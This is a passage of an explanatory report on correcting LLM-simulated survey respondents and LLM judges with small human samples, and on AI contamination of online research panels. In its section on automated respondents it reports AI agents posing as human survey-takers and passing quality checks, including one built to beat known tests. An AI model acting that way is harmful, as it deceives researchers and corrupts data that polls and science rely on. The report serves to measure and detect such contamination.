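With 200 answers split evenly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. If the simulated sample is very large and the pollster uses the best weight, the variance (the standard error squared) shrinks by the factor 1 − r², where r is the correlation. Researchers usually convert this into an effective sample size, the number of real answers that would be equally precise without a simulation:

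effective sample size = number of real answers / (1 − r²)

| Correlation | Standard error | 200 answers are worth, best weight | 200 answers are worth, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 points | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 points | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 points | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 points | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The last column, which assumes that simulated answers vary as much as real ones, shows why the weight matters. With a weight of 1 and a correlation below 0.5, the simulation adds more noise than it removes, and the pollster would do better to ignore it.

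The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they imitated. At that correlation, simulating an entire city is about as useful as eight extra interviews, which would cost $36 at Verasight's prices.

A simulation with an accurate average can still be useless for this purpose. If a model gives every person the same 50 percent chance of supporting the bus lane, both simulated means are 50 and the correction is always zero. A model that rates everyone 30 points too high but ranks them perfectly would be far more useful. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points out that the simulations' lack of variety therefore directly hinders correcting them.

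### What the real sample has to be like

The real people must be a random sample of the population the pollster wants to know about. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the bias cancels because both simulated means estimate the model's average answer for that population. Suppose the pollster recruits the 200 people at bus stops instead. They will like the bus lane more than other people of the same age and education, so the model's error on them won't match its error on the city. The correction will produce a wrong estimate with a misleadingly small margin of error.

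This limits the method's use in polling, where the main worry is that the few people who answer differ from everyone else. Wei and Zhu (2026) warn in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that prediction-powered inference doesn't fix that problem. If the real answers are unrepresentative in ways that weighting misses, the corrected estimate is too.

The pollster also can't use the same answers to train the model and to measure its error. A model fine-tuned on the 200 people will look more accurate on them than it is on anyone else. The formulas are unreliable for very small samples. In the simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), they were noticeably off with fewer than 20 real answers.

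Finally, each new question needs its own real answers, because a model's error on one question is a poor guide to its error on another. Hullman and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check a model against some human results and then trust it in related cases. They point out that in Cui and colleagues' replications, models reproduced most of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who had checked only the effects that were significant in people would have been badly misled about the rest.

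### Results with 100 real answers

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, including Gligorić, 2025) is the most direct test of the method on simulated respondents. The team used the diet part of the US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey and two Pew questions, on whether people live better than their parents did and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They simulated respondents in four ways, using small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and corrected the results with 100 real answers per question. The table gives averages over the three questions, with errors as a percentage of the true value.

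| What the model had to go on | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Traits and a summary of the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other Pew surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Some uncorrected results were absurd. When Llama was given only demographic traits, the Americans it simulated ate more than 5,000 kilocalories a day, about three times as much as real Americans. After correction, the estimate was off by 4.5 percent.

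Nearly all of this large improvement comes from the 100 real people. The best weight for the simulation averaged 0.15 on the diet question, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly the real means. The simulation itself added the equivalent of one to seven respondents, as the last column shows. The best result was on diet, where adding a summary of earlier answers brought the effective sample size of 100 people to about 114. Giving the simulation a weight of 1 cut the effective sample size by 32 to 43 percent on average.

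Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning increased the precision gain, but also the error and uncertainty. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, unless the aim is a better model for follow-up questions that nobody will check.

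A correction for the whole population can make the results for one group worse. One such correction to a fine-tuned model's diet estimates cut the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. It shifted the estimates for men and women by the same amount, although the model's errors for the two groups were different. A pollster could correct each group separately, but only with enough real answers from each, and a sample of 100 people contains very few members of a small minority.

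The method doesn't improve predictions about individuals either. Even the best simulation was off by an average of 815 kilocalories per person, compared with an average intake of 1,766.

### Larger surveys and better predictors

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, the General Social Survey and a national health survey. They simulated everyone else using census records of more than three million people, with traits such as age, education, occupation and income. Their best language models raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.8 percent on the General Social Survey and 2.6 percent on the health survey. The General Social Survey had 3,544 people, so the gain there was equivalent to about 100 more interviews.

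Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5 and 12.2 percent. The correction works with any prediction, so a pollster with good past data has little reason to use a language model. Even these gains depended heavily on the question, reaching about 35 percent for questions like self-rated health but staying small for many social and political attitudes. Gains were also usually smaller for adjusted differences between groups than for averages. This is discouraging for researchers who hope to use simulations to detect small differences, where they most need extra precision.

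Language models have an advantage when there are no past answers to a question to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. By the formula above, that correlation would make 200 answers about as informative as 250. But few answers are as easy to predict from someone's age and income as self-rated health.

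Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that correction alone improves estimates only slightly, but that a simulation can also help decide which people to ask which questions. They used Toubia and colleagues' digital twins and a large 2024 election survey. The best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the twin data and 40 of 133 in the survey, so the model contributed nothing on those questions. Across all questions, correction reduced the squared error by 3.6 percent in the twin data and 1.5 percent in the survey.

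They then gave more respondents to the questions on which the simulation was least useful. The best number for each question is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction. Suppose a company can afford 400 answers in total to two questions, one about paying extra for an oat-milk latte and one about banning gas stoves, and people's answers vary equally on both. If the simulation's answers have a correlation with people's answers of 0.8 on the latte question and 0 on the stove question, the remaining variances are in the ratio 0.36 to 1, and their square roots 0.6 to 1. The company should therefore collect 150 answers about lattes and 250 about stoves.

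The company doesn't know these correlations before the survey, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past questions to predict them from the wording. Bad predictions waste some money but don't bias the results. The method reduced squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent in total, roughly as much as adding 12 to 13 percent more respondents would. Some of that gain probably doesn't require a simulation, because statisticians have long known to collect more answers where people's answers vary more. The method also requires different people to answer different questions, but many polls ask everyone every question.

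### Corrections learned from other questions

Measuring a model's errors on old questions and applying the correction to new ones would be much cheaper. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) trained a small model to do this by predicting the real average from a question's text and many simulated answers to it. They gave it all the simulated answers instead of their mean because very different patterns of answers can have the same mean, and the real average may tend to differ between those patterns.

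On questions it hadn't trained on, this cut the error in the predicted averages by 44 percent for the digital-twin survey, 51 percent for a set of Pew opinion questions and 58 percent for school mathematics questions. For individual profiles, the largest cut in error was 71 percent, also in mathematics. A version given no simulated answers did almost as well there, with an error of 10.5 compared with 10.1 for the full method and 34.5 for the uncorrected simulation. Most of that improvement therefore came from the human data.

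Jiang and Liu chose the test questions at random from the same surveys, so many probably resembled the training questions. Their method would probably work less well on an unfamiliar subject. It also gives a prediction without a margin of error, so it can't replace a real sample when someone needs to know how wrong the answer might be.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use past questions to set the margin of error for simulated answers. Suppose 40 percent of real students can solve a problem, but 60 percent of simulated ones can. A margin of error based on 10 simulated students is wide enough to include the real 40 percent, but one based on 1,000 is too narrow to include it because it is centred on 60 percent. They find the largest number of simulated answers for which the margin still includes the real result on, say, 95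 percent of past questions, then use that number for new questions of the same kind.

They interpret this number, after adjusting for a safety factor, as the number of real people a simulation is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on Pew's opinion questions, the most of eight models, but none of the eight was worth more than about 20 on school mathematics. A random sample of 58 people has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points on an evenly split question. All eight models are now old, but newer models aren't necessarily worth more. The newest of the eight, GPT-5 mini, did worse on opinions than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

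### Judges and text labels

The same correction works when the model grades work instead of imitating a respondent. A developer might have an LLM judge grade 10,000 chatbot answers and have people grade 200 of them. If the judge passes 80 percent of all the answers and 82 percent of the 200, while people pass 74 percent of the 200, a weight of 0.7 gives a corrected pass rate of 74 + 0.7 × (80 − 82), or 72.6 percent. The judge's general leniency cancels out in the subtraction because it raises both of the judge's pass rates.

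This is a much better use of the method because judges agree with people far more closely than simulated respondents do. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Cohen's kappa is about equal to the correlation if the judge and the people pass items at similar rates. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 4.6 had kappas of 0.65 and 0.71 with people, which would make 200 human verdicts equivalent to about 350 to 400. The gain would be much smaller on flattery, where judges and people often disagreed.

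Developers ranking chatbots may want to use most of the 200 answers to compare chatbots that are nearly tied, rather than choose the answers completely at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to rankings where earlier results influence which pair people compare next.

Researchers who use models to label text face a similar choice. To find out how many of 100,000 posts contain insults, they would like people to check the posts the model is unsure about, but those posts aren't typical. They can instead give every post a known chance of a human check, with a higher chance for the uncertain ones, and weight the results to correct for the difference. A checked post that had a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times, and one that had a 1 in 2 chance counts twice. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with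 Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds on this approach so that the margin of error stays valid whenever the researchers decide to stop checking.

### An aid or a replacement?

Prediction-powered inference still requires researchers to collect real answers to every question from a proper random sample of people. The simulation only makes the estimates from those answers more precise. Wei and Zhu accept this and argue that surveys should use AI predictions in this way.

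A simulation is still valuable if it lets a pollster survey fewer people. For the same precision, the pollster can cut the sample by a share of about r², where r is the correlation between simulated and human answers. With a correlation of 0.7, 102 people give the same precision as 200, which saves about $440 at Verasight's price of $4.50 each. With a correlation of 0.2, the pollster needs only eight fewer people. The savings would be largest for respondents who are expensive to recruit, such as specialist doctors, but a model may also predict their answers less accurately. Pollsters who weight their samples by age and education already get some of the benefit, because weighting uses much of the same information.

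Better models would increase the savings only up to a point, because even a perfect digital twin couldn't predict the 39 percent of variation that Ahn and colleagues found to be noise in people's answers. On questions like theirs, a perfect twin could give 200 real answers the precision of at most about 510, and a pollster who wanted the precision of 1,000 interviews would still need about 390. A pollster who knew that the twins had no overall bias could skip the interviews, but would need real answers to establish that.

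## Can simulated answers be told apart from real ones?

Most of the evidence on simulated people comes from comparing them with real ones. These comparisons go wrong if some of the "real" answers came from a model, and paid raters and survey-takers have an obvious reason to use one. Researchers often can't tell from the answer alone whether a model produced it, especially if it is just a ticked box. How the respondent typed the answer and how the researcher found the respondent are much better clues.

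### What contamination does to a comparison

If an LLM judge really agrees with people on 70 percent of answers, but a fifth of the raters secretly copy the same model's verdicts, measured agreement will be 76 percent (four fifths of 70, plus a fifth of 100). The same problem weakens attempts to correct a simulation with a small human sample. If a simulated poll is 10 points too high, and a tenth of the 200 "people" in the human sample are really the same model, the correction removes only 9 of the 10 points.

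A model can influence human raters even when they don't copy its answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers showed crowd workers a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the workers any faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. When the researchers scored models against these labels instead of unassisted ones, F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

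*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that LLM contamination matters most for tasks where human judgment is the standard, such as choosing the better of two answers or spotting toxic comments.

### How often do people ask a chatbot?

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) lists several alarming early estimates of how often online workers and survey participants use language models. In one, 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, seemed to have used a language model to summarise a text. In another, 34 percent of online survey participants said they had used one. The first estimate is a poor guide to ordinary surveys because a chatbot can summarise a text in seconds.

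The best evidence so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026), because it draws on records of what people asked ChatGPT. The study covered 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week and worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. They shared their chat histories and records of 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions, and this share didn't grow detectably between December 2022 and February 2026.

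About 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely. The 21 workers who used it most often accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Removing those workers would cut the overall share of assisted submissions to 0.4 percent.

In 55 percent of the submissions where workers used ChatGPT, it supplied an answer about something personal, such as an attitude or a preference. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector only checks open-ended questions. Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the same share as for the others. They paid for all 60 where the study's instructions, visible in the chat, had banned AI.

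The true rate could be higher than 1 percent, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it on studies more than other workers do.

Participants use AI far more in some kinds of study than in the average one. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared 928 Prolific participants' keystroke counts with the length of their answers. About 9 percent had submitted text they seemed not to have typed. In simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank experimental effects by up to 10 percent, which raised the number of participants needed by up to 30 percent.

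Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in 2025 and recorded keystrokes and pasting. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of Prolific participants of using an AI model, compared with more than 80 percent on MTurk. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced the use of models but made the data worse. On Prolific, where suspected use was already rare, they found none among 50 people they had asked not to use AI. They could not confirm their suspicions on either platform.

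### Automated respondents

A program that completes whole surveys by itself could do much more damage than a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for help. In 2025 the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood showed in *PNAS* that an AI agent could give coherent survey answers and pass standard quality checks. He argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation exists and that "we just need the will to implement it".

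Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but argue that Westwood didn't show that agents can join a managed panel, build up a credible history and take surveys repeatedly without the platform noticing. They also object that nobody can check his results because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

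*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found them almost only on MTurk, and their answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. In a separate trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't verify it because the company hadn't released the detector.

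Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took a survey in person, and on a range of AI agents. More than 16 percent of the people failed some of the tests, so using those tests would have greatly overstated the number of bots on any platform. They kept five tests, including one of typing patterns. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five, but every commercial agent given simple instructions did. They then gave the survey to respondents from seven platforms.

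| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | not studied |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | People who seemed not to have typed their answers | about 9% | not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using a model for a written answer | under 10% | over 80% |
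| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated respondents | 1% or less on all platforms except MTurk | 11–16% |

These studies measured different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but MTurk did much worse than Prolific in all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that MTurk announced it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

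When agents are rare, even a good test can flag more people than agents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, and the five tests catch all of them. If the other 990 fail at the 2.4 percent rate of people tested in person, the tests will also flag about 24 of them, so most of the respondents a researcher throws out will be human. The failure rate on Prolific was 6 percent, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

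Several of the simulations in this report used Verasight's panel as their benchmark, so its failure rate matters here. Nine of the 105 Verasight respondents, or 8.6 percent, failed a test. After allowing for false alarms, perhaps 6 percent were agents. If they all answered exactly as the simulated Americans in THESEUS did, the simulation's true average error would be about 7.0 points instead of 6.6. Contamination on that scale is too small to change an assessment of the method.

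Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged respondents, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer statistically significant.

One agent passed all the tests it attempted, but its designer knew exactly what the tests were. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. That expense is a good deterrent for now, but it will be a weaker one if agents become cheaper.

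Some survey respondents who appear to be bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who found an international trade in survey-taking, including Facebook posts selling MTurk worker IDs. Surveys that anyone with the link can take are especially vulnerable to fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

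### Pew's test of three screening methods

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, written for Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) tested three ways to remove bogus respondents, who race through surveys for the reward. The data came from a survey of 11,114 Americans who had signed up to take online surveys and answered this one just after the 2024 presidential election.

Respondents answered trap questions about things that almost certainly weren't true of them, such as having visited the International Space Station (10 percent said yes) or using Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist (6 percent). An automated service from CloudResearch checked their devices and their answers to a few preliminary questions. For voter-file matching, Pew asked for a name and address and kept only people it could find in a national database of voters.

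Mercer couldn't know which respondents were bogus, so he measured the signs of careless answering that remained after each method:

| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated service | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
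| Average effect of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed genuine respondents. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3 percent of them said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Declining was therefore a better sign of a real person than agreeing. The method also dropped people who weren't registered to vote, and it kept some bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

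All three methods also made the election estimate less accurate. Without screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied, although Trump had won by about 2 points. Trap questions put Harris ahead by 3 points, the automated service by 6 and voter-file matching by 7. The genuine respondents leaned too far toward Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, bogus respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, so Mercer thinks many of them name the winner.

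Only 1 percent of the written answers looked AI-generated, but those were easy to spot, and Mercer warns that there may have been subtler ones. The data are also two years old.

### Opt-in and random-sample panels

The people in Mercer's test came from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Panels recruited by random sampling, like Pew's own, draw from a list of home addresses, and only people who are invited can join. In a 2023 comparison, 8 percent of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent on random-sample panels.

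Members of a random-sample panel can still paste questions into a chatbot, but they can't do it on a large scale. In Pew Research Center's interview, Kennedy imagines a fraudster who runs five AI accounts on opt-in sites and could make $30,000 a month if each account took 200 one-dollar surveys a day. A member of Pew's panel has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, so they could earn at most about $22 by cheating.

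Kennedy says opt-in polls can still be accurate about the opinions of adults as a whole on subjects such as presidential approval. They are much less reliable about young adults and rare behaviour, and false results have led news organisations to retract stories. These errors also affect tests of simulated respondents. About 10 percent of the supposed 18- to 29-year-olds in Mercer's survey said yes to nearly everything, so an accurate simulation of real young people could look inaccurate when compared with that survey.

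Random samples also have a problem, because few of the people pollsters invite take part. Platforms such as Prolific are a compromise, where people sign up themselves but the platform checks their identities and can follow their behaviour over time.

### What researchers have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, updated *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the updated code, simulated respondents, including digital twins, don't count as research participants. Researchers must identify them as AI-generated and must not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created.

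Researchers also have to explain how they generated the simulated answers and how many human answers they collected. If they combine the two, they must make clear that not all the participants were human. They must also disclose what they used AI for, and at what stage people checked its output. In May, an AAPOR task force published Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), along with a tool to help with disclosure.

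AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow its code, but only its members have promised to. For academic research, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* proposes a minimum reporting checklist for online studies vulnerable to AI use. This would address the opposite case, where researchers believe their respondents are human.

### Simulations published as polls

In the best-documented case, the American policy organisation Heartland Forward published *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) in March, three months before AAPOR changed its code. The document put support for extending Medicaid coverage after childbirth at 75.7 percent. The figures came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI. Heartland Forward explained this at the end of the document, but its press release described the method as both "simulation-based polling" and "surveying general-population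 adults".

Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported, as new findings, that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios later added that Aaru, the source of the findings, is "an AI simulation research firm". *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a New York Times essay by Weatherby and Recht, calls the findings "made up". That is too harsh if it means Aaru invented the numbers, since a simulation is a prediction and can be right. But readers of the original story had no way to know that nobody had answered any questions.

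The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) found a second simulated "poll" in the same week, from The Public Sentiment Institute. It decided to exclude all simulated results from its averages, including those that mix real and simulated people. Averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations are likely to share the same ones. 50+1 also warns of a feedback loop in which companies build simulations from polls that already contain simulated answers.

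Disclosure rules can't stop someone who is willing to lie. In August, according to the Associated Press's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (2026), a previously unknown company called Median Strategies published at least three polls in three states, using answers it had made up rather than simulated. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, cited one as evidence that her re-election campaign was gaining momentum. AAPOR (2026) responded by advising journalists to ask pollsters about their methods, especially when a result is new or unexpected.
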